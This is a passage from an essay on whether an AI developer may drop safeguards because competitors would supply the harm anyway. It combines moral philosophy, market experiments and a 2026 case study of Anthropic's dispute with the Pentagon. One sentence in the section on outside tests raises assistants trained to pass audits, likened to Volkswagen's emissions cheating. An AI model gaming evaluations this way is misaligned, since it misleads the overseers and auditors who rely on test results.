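The best-known example is in Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that does research for chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George and the job would go to someone with no such scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

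Utilitarians think the right act is the one that does the most for everyone's wellbeing, so for them George should obviously take the job. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, as opposed to other people's.

George's case for refusing is weaker than the developer's in one respect, because his refusal would speed up the weapons research, whereas we have assumed that the student's second tool does the same harm as the first. George also has far more to lose, since he would give up his family's income and the developer would give up a request worth a few cents.

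Utilitarians might accuse George of squeamishness, of putting his own feelings before other people's interests. Williams replied that this accusation adds no new consideration, because George's feelings seem irrational only from a utilitarian point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life projects. The accusation of squeamishness is more convincing against a company, because a company has no life projects in that sense. But an engineer whose manager wants a safeguard removed does have such projects, and may be in much the same position as George.

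### Harms that people do together

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should divide the harm and count each bean as a hundredth of a lunch.

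Glover's principle doesn't help with the student's picture, because each bandit adds a tiny amount to a large harm, whereas the developer does all of the harm, which would have happened anyway. The principle fits diffuse damage better, such as when thousands of slightly misleading product reviews together make all reviews useless.

Derek Parfit discussed a case closer to the developer's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act that makes nobody worse off by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In his view, the people responsible are the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

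With the student, however, only one tool makes the picture. The others could have made it but weren't used, so they are more like a second gunman who never had to fire. Parfit's idea works better for policies than for single pictures. If every developer lets its tool make such images, their policies together leave the classmate unprotected, and no developer can point to the others as the real cause. The group also includes anyone who published a model without safeguards, even though they can no longer withdraw it.

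In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan tried to show that single acts matter more than they seem to. He imagined a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order, which causes 25 more birds to be killed. A customer who doesn't know whether their purchase will trigger an order should therefore expect to cause one death per chicken bought, since 1/25 × 25 = 1.

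Julia Nefsky replied in the same year, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, that whether the expected harm outweighs the benefit depends on the details of the case. She also argued that some harms may have no trigger, because no single contribution makes a noticeable difference.

The student's request supports Nefsky's point about details. If ten tools could make the picture, one developer's refusal protects the classmate only if the other nine also refuse. If each of those refuses half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all nine refuse is 1 in 512. In the butcher's shop, a customer has a small chance of triggering an order for a large batch of chickens, but here the developer has a small chance of preventing just one picture, so the expected effect of refusing is about a five-hundredth of a picture. If the student already has a downloaded model that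 never refuses, the expected effect is zero.

### Reasons to refuse when it changes nothing

A developer might refuse simply because it should not be the one that wrongs the classmate. Glover called this kind of view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, will answer that the refusal does nothing for the classmate if someone else makes the picture, and that caring more about who makes it than about whether it exists looks like vanity.

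That is a fair answer to a developer that cares only about its record, but the same reason can also be put from the classmate's point of view. The classmate has a complaint against the company that made the picture, and that complaint stands even if another company would have made it. They have no such complaint against a company that refused. This reason is weaker for the tenant, because the landlord decides what to send, the letters are lawful, and the developer only helps.

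Parfit's argument gives the developer a different reason to refuse, which is that it should not join a group that does harm together. A consequentialist can reply that leaving the group doesn't reduce the harm and only changes who shares the blame. Another of Parfit's examples supports this reply. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth is ready to step in. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Parfit thought you should go elsewhere because someone else will take your place. The consequentialist can then ask why being replaceable releases us from a good deed but not from the duty to avoid a bad one. One answer is that the miners lose nothing when you leave and nobody wrongs them, whereas the company that made the picture wrongs the classmate.

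Nefsky later suggested, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that we can have a reason to act if our act could help bring about a good outcome, even if it isn't decisive, provided the outcome is still open. As long as developers as a group might still stop making such pictures, one developer's refusal can help bring that about. But if a student already has an unguarded model at home, a refusal can no longer help prevent that student from making them.

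A developer might also refuse in order to maintain the norm among engineers, users and rivals that decent companies don't make such pictures. Consequentialists can accept this reason, but they will treat it as an effect to be estimated like any other. Williams distrusted such estimates. He complained that writers appeal to remote effects, such as the damage one lie does to honesty in general, when they want a respectable answer and have little evidence for it. He also thought George's refusal would set no significant precedent, since hardly anyone would hear of it and other chemists had probably made up their minds.

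A developer is much more visible than George. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules, rivals read them, and public expectations of AI have not settled, so a developer's refusal may affect norms enough to matter. But a developer that relies on this effect can no longer assume that refusing changes nothing, and it needs evidence that anyone follows its example.

### What a firm owes when its competitors behave worse

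Joseph Heath, a philosopher of business, argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that firms may do things to each other that would be unkind elsewhere, such as trying to take away a rival's customers, because competition benefits society. They may do so only as far as society benefits. Markets serve society well when prices reflect costs and buyers know what they are getting, so firms should not seek profit from market failures such as externalities, even when the law allows it. Heath's argument therefore doesn't permit a developer to attract landlords by helping them take advantage of tenants' ignorance.

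Heath's *Business Ethics and Moral Motivation* (2008) also includes "everyone else is doing it" among the excuses that let people with ordinary values break rules without feeling like criminals. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) give the example of Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse him.

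Heath's view is harder to apply when only one firm follows it. Its main justification is that markets work better when firms do not exploit market failures, but one firm's restraint may not improve the market if rivals take the same business. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a related general result, the theory of the second best, in 1956. It holds that when one condition for an efficient market fails, meeting the remaining conditions does not necessarily improve the outcome.

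A defender of Heath could compare the developer to a cyclist whose rivals take drugs. The cyclist can complain and demand tests, but the rivals' cheating doesn't make doping fair. It does affect how much we can ask of the cyclist, because few people would blame someone for failing to keep up or for leaving the sport. Similarly, competitors' conduct can limit how large a sacrifice a developer owes third parties without making every harm acceptable. A remark about the tenant's $4,000 is such a small sacrifice that this limit hardly matters, but a protection that would bankrupt the company could exceed it.

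In *Business Ethics without Stakeholders* (2006), Heath also argues that firms should not oppose regulation designed to correct market failures. A developer that blames competitors for its low standards therefore has a weak excuse if it lobbies against rules that would bind those competitors.

### How the excuse makes itself true

Three developers could each dislike making the student's picture but make it anyway because each expects the other two to. All three would be right about the others, yet none would want the result. If each expected the others to refuse, its own refusal would protect the classmate, and all three might refuse.

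The model of Falk, Neuber and Szech makes this precise. Let *c* be how bad a developer considers the harm, as a multiple of the profit it would give up by refusing, and let *p* be the chance that its refusal is decisive. A developer that cares only about outcomes refuses if

*p* × *c* > 1.

Suppose *c* is 4, so the developer refuses if *p*, the chance that all its rivals refuse, is above 25%. If it expects each of its two rivals to refuse with a probability of 90%, *p* is 81% and it refuses. If it expects 40%, *p* is 16% and it makes the picture. Three developers with identical values can therefore all refuse or all make the picture, depending on what they expect of each other, and either outcome confirms those expectations. Refusal by everyone is harder to sustain with more competitors. With ten rivals that each refuse with a probability of 80%, *p* is only 11%.

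Developers also differ in how much they care, which can lead them to comply one after another. Those with the lowest *c* comply even when they are decisive. That lowers *p* for the rest, so developers with a slightly higher *c* start to comply, which lowers *p* again. Falk and colleagues call this "moral unraveling". Even companies that would have given up a great deal of money to prevent the harm on their own can end up complying.

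The excuse is therefore a poor defense for developers as a group, since each one's excuse depends on the others being willing to do the same thing. A single developer may still be right that another would do it. And where an unguarded open-weight model is easy to use, the excuse is true no matter how many commercial developers rely on it, because the determined student would still get the picture if they all refused.

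A developer training an assistant also chooses a policy for millions of conversations, rather than deciding about one student at a time. A particular student might well have found another tool, but it is less likely that all of them would. If 100,000 students are refused and 99.9% of them succeed elsewhere, refusing still prevents 100 pictures. The policy may still not be worthwhile, because its drawbacks also grow with the number of conversations. But such a policy rarely achieves nothing, so a developer that wants to drop one usually has to argue that it achieves too little to justify its drawbacks.

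### The charge of keeping clean hands

Some people not only excuse the developer that complies but also blame the one that refuses. In October 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then a government minister, replied that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place and would have fewer scruples. Applied to AI, the charge is that a developer that refuses the landlord will lose the property-management firm's business to a company that doesn't care about tenants at all. On this view, the developer avoids taking part in the harm but leaves the tenants it could have protected worse off.

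This is a serious charge against a company like Anthropic, which says it exists to have influence. Suppose the firm's account earns the developer $2 million in profit a year, and the firm's letters cost 250 tenants $4,000 each, or $1 million in total. If displacement is complete, the tenants lose that money whatever the developer does, and the $2 million could pay for work that protects other people. The developer is then like Parfit's rescuer, who does more good elsewhere. But if only 60% of the harm moves to a rival, refusing saves the tenants $400,000. To justify keeping the account, the developer then has to use the profit to benefit other third parties by more than that.

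Companies can easily promise such gains, which outsiders would struggle to check. Falk and colleagues note that claims about the good side effects of taking part may often be mere excuses. A developer could also use the same reasoning to give up the next protection and the one after that. If it does so every time, it will keep its influence but have no protections left, so it needs to decide in advance which ones it would keep even if it lost customers.

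Williams's other example illustrates a strong version of the charge. A captain about to execute twenty people offers to release nineteen if Jim, a foreign visitor, will shoot one. The prisoners beg Jim to accept. Williams allowed that Jim might be right to do it and objected mainly to the idea that the answer was obvious. Unlike Jim, a developer that writes the landlord's letters to gain future influence usually can't say whom it will save, and the tenants haven't agreed to the exchange.

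Even a successful version of this argument might not fully excuse the developer. Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action* (1973) that a politician may be right to do something terrible for the public good and still be guilty of a wrong. On that view, a developer that was right to keep the account would still owe something to the 250 tenants. The developer can often avoid this choice, because an assistant that writes the letters and mentions the payment will keep most landlords as customers. The charge is weakest in the student's case, where the wrong is grave and complying would preserve very little influence.

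### How people use the excuse in experiments

Experiments on this subject began with the broader question of how markets affect moral values. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. Deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. Other participants were paired as buyer and seller and bargained over how to divide €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they agreed. Of the sellers, 72.2% accepted €10 or less. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk said that people in markets with many traders can also tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't.

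The two-person version can't show that people use this excuse, because either person could save the mouse by refusing to trade. It may not show that markets lower standards either. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that people deciding alone had made one choice, while traders had ten rounds and counted as willing if they agreed to trade even once. They repeated the experiment with a donation for leprosy surgery in place of the mouse and found a similar gap, with 41.2% of people deciding alone counted as willing, against 74.5% of traders. Most of that gap came from the extra rounds. The figures were 41.2% and 41.8% when both groups had one round, and 69.4% and 74.5% when both had ten, which is not a statistically significant difference.

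Others also doubted the original conclusion. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the original results supported the opposite interpretation. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, found that responsible behavior in a laboratory market generally survived stronger competition between sellers, although it was slightly less common there than in individual decisions.

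To test the excuse, researchers have to make participants replaceable. Falk, Neuber and Szech assigned eight mice to each group of eight people. Each person could take €10 or nothing, and if anyone took the money, all eight mice died. In a second experiment, each person chose between €10 and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. If anyone took the €10, the group's entire €120 donation was cancelled.

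Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, where every trade canceled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades gave buyer and seller €3.80 to share, and the last only €0.20. In one version, each person could make at most three trades, so anyone who held back reduced the total number of trades. In another, each person could make all fifteen trades, so others could make any trade that someone declined.

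| Study | Choice | Took or sought the money when they could prevent harm | Took or sought the money when others could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Falk and colleagues | Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% |
| Falk and colleagues | Charity, second round | about 40% | 70.8% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Vaccines, last trades | 32% | 83% |

In the experiments with mice and the charity, the excuse had a moderate effect at first and a larger one once people had seen a donation fail. Every mouse in the groups died, but the excuse was not the main reason. Even if each person were only as likely to take the money as people were when alone, which was 46%, the chance that all eight would refuse is below 1%. Similarly, a few permissive developers are enough to make the picture available, even if nobody relies on the excuse.

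When people in the charity experiment chose one after another, almost everyone took the money once someone before them had destroyed the donation. Releasing an unguarded open-weight model may affect later developers similarly. But in the first round, at least, the people who chose first were no more selfish than people deciding alone. In the second round, after most groups had lost their donation, 76.7% of those who chose first took the money.

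Ziegler and colleagues found a much larger effect. The market reached 78.3% of the volume that purely selfish traders would have reached when each person could make only three trades, and 99% when people were fully replaceable. Only 9% of the same people, deciding alone, would have canceled a first donation to receive €0.20 themselves. Groups of people with similar, moderate concern for the charity made 99.8% of the possible trades, so a few unscrupulous traders did not cause the effect.

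People's expectations about others seem to have driven much of their behavior. Before one of the late trades, Ziegler and colleagues showed some participants an earlier session in which many people were still trading and showed others one in which nobody was. Among those whose turn it was to make the first offers, 70% of those who saw the active session tried to trade, compared with 44% of those who saw the inactive one. This is good evidence that believing "someone else will do it" makes people more willing to do it themselves. It also suggests that a developer's visible refusal could influence others, though a company's board has more time to think than the students, who had 14 seconds to make an offer.

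Falk and colleagues found that, in each experiment, about 18% of participants who were certain that refusing would make no difference still refused, though the figure from the charity experiment comes from only three people out of 17. Most participants behaved more like consequentialists than like Williams.

### When a social norm limits the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people use the replacement excuse to justify narrowly selfish choices. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that where no social norm condemned the selfish act, people were more inclined to do it if someone else could do it in their place. Where a norm classified the act as immoral, people did not use the excuse. The published version is more cautious, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits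 the excuse.

Ziegler and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They paid participants to guess how others in their session would judge someone who canceled a donation for €1. On average, participants rated it at best "somewhat socially inappropriate", and the ratings were about the same whether or not traders were replaceable. So a norm existed, and trading in the unrestricted market did not weaken it further, but people disregarded it, and one participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness had almost made them cry.

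The two findings are compatible if the strength of the norm matters. "Somewhat inappropriate" is mild disapproval, and people may stop acting on it once they see others profiting. A norm that almost everyone shares and feels strongly about might hold up better, although nobody has tested this with AI developers. If strong norms do hold up better, the excuse should tempt developers more in the landlord's case, where many people would regard the letters as underhanded but ordinary business. A developer that made sexual images of a student's classmate could hardly expect the public to accept the excuse that another company would have done it.

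Norms can also be stronger than market behavior suggests. After trading in the markets where each person could make several trades, participants underestimated how much their peers cared about the donations. Developers who judge their competitors only by what they sell could make the same mistake and give up a protection that most of those competitors would also have preferred to keep.

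## Whether reputation can pay for protection

A developer that refuses to let its assistant harm third parties may lose business, even if its competitors also dislike the harm. The protection would be much easier to keep if treating third parties well brought in enough money to cover its cost. Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, ask whether firms in competitive markets can keep sacrificing profit for society's benefit. A firm whose reputation earns back the cost of its good conduct doesn't face that problem, because it sacrifices no profit.

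The economist Robert Frank explained how this might work in *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* (1996). He started from commitment problems, in which people would do better if they could bind themselves in advance not to exploit somebody. Suppose a shop owner wants to open a branch in a distant town, where she can't watch the manager. An honest manager would make both of them richer, but one who cares only about money would cheat her, so she will open the branch only if she finds someone she believes would be honest unobserved. That person gives up something each time they don't cheat, but their honesty got them the job. Frank thought responsible firms could survive in a similar way, by winning trust, loyalty and good staff that other firms have to pay more for.

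### Where the money could come from

Some customers prefer a company because they approve of how it treats other people. A developer with enough of these customers gains business by protecting third parties. But users dislike being refused, so most of this support probably comes from people who never trigger the protection themselves.

Businesses may want assistants to protect third parties because they fear lawsuits and scandals. A property-management firm can't check every letter its staff write, so its managers might welcome a remark about the tenant's payment even if the employee writing the letter finds it annoying. Firms have this incentive only if the harm could also hurt them, which is doubtful for the landlord's letters because they are legal. The incentive is much stronger for a school that buys an assistant for its pupils, since the school would drop any product that made the student's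 picture.

Staff may also accept less money to work for a company they respect. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, also from 1996, Frank reported that Cornell students offered a hypothetical choice of jobs wanted about $24,000 a year more, on average, to write advertisements for Camel cigarettes than for the American Cancer Society. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* uses data from real firms and finds that companies that match their employees' gifts to charity have higher labor productivity and appear more often among the "100 Best Companies to Work For", though such companies may simply be well run in other ways. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so even a small effect would be valuable. If 3,000 employees each accepted $20,000 a year less, their employer would save $60 million a year.

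Frank's argument also suggests that users might trust an assistant more because it treats other people with restraint. A landlord who watches an assistant hide a payment from a tenant learns that it will hide things when told to. The developer, or the firm behind the property app, might tell it to hide a fee from the landlord. People can admire a ruthless lawyer because he works only for them, but an assistant has several principals. Few landlords will think this through over one letter, though a company might before it gives an assistant access to its accounts.

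Some evidence suggests that competition can encourage responsible conduct. Flammer (2015) studied cuts in American import tariffs, which exposed domestic manufacturers to more foreign competition, and found that the affected companies did more for social responsibility. Studying tariff cuts helps to isolate the effect of competition, because managers don't choose them. In an ordinary comparison of companies, managers who think long-term might have chosen both less competitive markets and socially responsible policies. However, measures of social responsibility usually include how a firm treats its staff and customers, who can reward it, unlike a third party such as a tenant.

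### What the public can see

People can reward good conduct only if they notice it, connect it with the right company and believe that it is sincere. None of these is likely in the landlord's case. A tenant who gets a letter mentioning the $4,000 does not know that an assistant suggested the sentence. The landlord does know, and may resent it. Even if the tenant found out, they were never a customer and might not need an assistant.

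Let *k* be the business a developer loses, on average, each time its assistant protects someone, *q* the chance that the public hears about it and credits the right company, and *R* the profit the developer then gains. Protection pays for itself if

*q* × *R* > *k*.

If each remark loses the developer 10 cents and one in 100,000 becomes public, each publicized case has to bring in more than $10,000 for the developer to come out ahead. A story about a relocation payment seems unlikely to bring in that much.

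People notice a harm more easily than the prevention of one. The classmate may find the picture, learn which tool made it and go to the police or a newspaper. If one picture in 10,000 leads to a scandal that costs the developer $5 million, each picture costs it $500 on average, far more than the student pays for a subscription. Reputation can therefore give a well-known developer a good reason to refuse the student. It does much less to protect the tenant, because the tenant will blame the landlord for the letters and won't ask what tool wrote them.

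Even when the public hears about a company's good conduct, customers who judge AI companies as a group give that company only a share of the credit. Companies also have trouble showing that they are sincere, because any company can announce that it cares about tenants. People sensibly give more weight to conduct that costs the company something, so the more obviously a protection pays for itself, the weaker it is as evidence of the company's character.

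Employees can judge whether a company protects third parties better than customers can, because they see what it does out of public view and know which managers argued for dropping a safeguard. But an engineer is more likely to resign over weapons than over letters about building works.

### Published rules and outside tests

Developers can make their conduct easier to see by publishing rules for their assistants, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. People can then know what a company has promised without seeing any particular conversation. Breaking a published rule also does more damage to a company's reputation, since critics can quote the promise. But rules are easy to write, and both companies concede that their models may not behave as intended.

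Outside tests could fill that gap. A tenants' association might send 500 versions of the landlord's request to each leading assistant every few months and publish how many of the letters mentioned the payment. The developer would then get credit for a policy covering millions of conversations, without waiting for a newspaper to report one of them. Companies in other industries often agree to such inspections. According to Kitzmueller (2012), in *Economic Perspectives on CSR*, more than a third of large firms had voluntary outside certification of their social and environmental standards.

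A developer might train its assistant to pass such tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests. If developers choose and pay the testers, the testers will be tempted to be lenient, like the garages in New York. A test of the ordinary Claude or ChatGPT also shows little about a property app whose owner has told the model not to comment on payments. Landlords could also use results published for tenants' advocates to find assistants that don't mention the payment.

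Published tests should therefore help most when many customers approve of a protection and few want to avoid it. Refusing to make sexual images of classmates fits that description. For the landlord's letters, publicity might drive away as many customers as it attracts.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026, Anthropic publicly kept two limits on the use of its technology, at great cost to itself. The dispute that followed is the best available test of whether a developer can profit from such conduct. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail.

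American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was subject to a looser usage policy than ordinary customers were. It could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

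That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

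Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns. This was the replacement excuse, made by a buyer. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a *supply chain risk*, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

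Amodei said on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

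### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon agreed to red lines with OpenAI that resembled Anthropic's, so Anthropic's refusal may have achieved more than giving a rival a contract.

In early March, after days of criticism, OpenAI amended the contract. Under the new terms, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a further agreement before using them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

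How much these terms protect anyone is hard to judge. In January, Hegseth had ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. If OpenAI's limits only repeat what the law already forbids, they don't address Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was not a neutral judge. Still, the amendments suggest that public backlash can change a replacement supplier's terms. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's demand, nobody would have compared OpenAI's contract with a stricter one.

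### What users did

Many people sided with Anthropic. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports that Claude reached first place among free iPhone apps in the United States that weekend. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, American uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% after OpenAI signed its deal. The other measures below also come from Digiday, with the earlier download figures calculated from the percentage changes it gives.

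| Measure | Period | Claude or Anthropic | ChatGPT or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US app downloads in a day (Similarweb) | February 28 to March 1 | about 109,600 to 185,510 | about 301,200 to 312,210 |
| Positive public narrative, out of 100 (Pulsar) | Before and after OpenAI's deal | 61.2 to 63.9 | 55.5 to 49.3 |
| US share among seven chatbot apps (Apptopia) | August 2025 to February 2026 | 1.5% to 4% | 57% to 42% |
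| Share of organizations that buy generative AI (Ramp) | A year earlier to March 2026 | 29% to 56% | slightly above 84% to 84% |

The 295% rise may represent only a small share of ChatGPT's users, since Digiday doesn't give the usual number of uninstalls. If 50,000 Americans delete the app on an ordinary day, the increase is about 147,500 people, or fewer than two in every 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users worldwide. People can also delete the app without canceling a subscription, and some probably reinstalled it later. On March 1, ChatGPT still had more downloads than Claude, and its downloads were up from the day before.

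Claude's download numbers alone don't support Digiday's suggestion that the $200 million Anthropic gave up may be the best marketing spending in Silicon Valley for years. Claude had about 75,900 more downloads on March 1 than on the previous day. If one in twenty of those extra users subscribed at $20 a month, they would bring in about $900,000 a year. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $100 million a year, so Anthropic would need about 110 such days to replace it. Business customers could make up the difference much faster, if the dispute attracted them.

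The longer-running figures mostly reflect other causes. Claude had already spent much of February among the top 20 free apps. The rise in organizations using Anthropic took a year, and Axios attributes Claude's success with businesses to several product launches. ChatGPT lost 15 points of its American app share between August and February, but Google's Gemini gained 12 of them and Claude only 2.5. Nearly all of that happened before the dispute peaked. Some people who left ChatGPT also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump.

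Pulsar's scores suggest that the public punished OpenAI more than it rewarded Anthropic. The gap between the two companies widened by 8.9 points, and OpenAI's decline accounted for 6.2 of them. A rival that takes business another developer has refused may therefore hurt its reputation, at least when the public is watching closely. If that happened regularly, rivals would have a reason to hesitate before accepting such business.

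Few protections will ever get this much attention. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for about two years without attracting many new users, until an attack by the president made them famous. In the same week, the company loosened its pledge to pause training dangerous models, which seems to have done little to reduce the enthusiasm. People responded to a dramatic confrontation, which a remark in a landlord's letter will never produce.

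These figures stop in March 2026, so they can't show whether the new users stayed. A better test would compare the share of people who installed Claude that weekend and were still using it six months later with the same share for people who joined in an ordinary week. Surveying business customers about why they chose or left a supplier would also help.

### Losses and help from rivals' staff

Many consumers were downloading Claude, but Lin reports that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full set of penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the entire value of the Pentagon agreement.

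A business that fears scandal may value a supplier with strict standards, but it may fear an angry government more. The same event therefore improved Anthropic's standing with part of the public and made it a riskier partner for companies that depend on federal contracts. Months later, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company's investor prospectus listed lost revenue and reputational harm as possible results of government hostility. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that the prospectus also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk.

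Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, also supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief they wrote in a personal capacity. This is evidence that researchers care how AI companies behave towards outsiders, as Frank's argument about staff requires. It doesn't show that any of them changed jobs or accepted lower pay.

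### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued on March 9 in both San Francisco and Washington. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the penalties on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label it was reviewing. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, the judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses had prompted the label. They thought the risk of financial harm to one company mattered less than the military's control over its technology during an active conflict.

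Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but not to impose sweeping penalties on a critic. She pointed out that officials had praised Anthropic for years while the two restrictions were in force, and that a Pentagon negotiator had written "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally made the designation.

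On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable because overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

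Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties, but the Washington decision left Claude excluded from military systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On November 20, with no decision yet announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

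The two courts' explanations have different implications for reputation. If Lin is right, Anthropic got into trouble because it argued in public, which is also how it won admirers. A developer can't earn a reputation for conduct that nobody hears about, but publicity may provoke a powerful customer that would have tolerated the same conduct in private. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the restrictions themselves were objectionable, and silence would not have protected the company.

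The government also reversed Frank's argument about trust. It told Lin that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", because the company might build its moral views into them. The same refusal to abandon principles under pressure that reassures people who share them alarms a customer that doesn't. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. Government lawyers replied that such models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

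### The dispute and the five premises

The dispute supports the premise that protecting third parties makes an assistant worse for some users. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to make of Claude, and Anthropic's limits restricted that choice, whether or not the Pentagon planned to use Claude in either of the prohibited ways.

The Pentagon found a new supplier within hours, but Hegseth allowed six months for the switch. Lin cites news reports that in April the NSA and NASA were beginning to use Mythos, a new and more capable Anthropic model. Even a furious customer may come back for a better product, as the earlier comparison of annoyance and quality suggests.

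The futility claim is weaker than it seemed on February 27. Although the whole contract moved to OpenAI, some of the harm may still have been prevented, because OpenAI's terms also restricted surveillance and became stricter after the public objected. Nobody outside the government can measure how much difference the switch made to surveillance. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there, so we also don't know how much surveillance its limits would have prevented.

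Anthropic also survived, which contradicts the strongest version of the elimination claim but is poor evidence that reputation pays for protection. When government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen, Lin replied that her injunction had preserved its business. The greatest threat to that business was a government order, not customers leaving for a better assistant.

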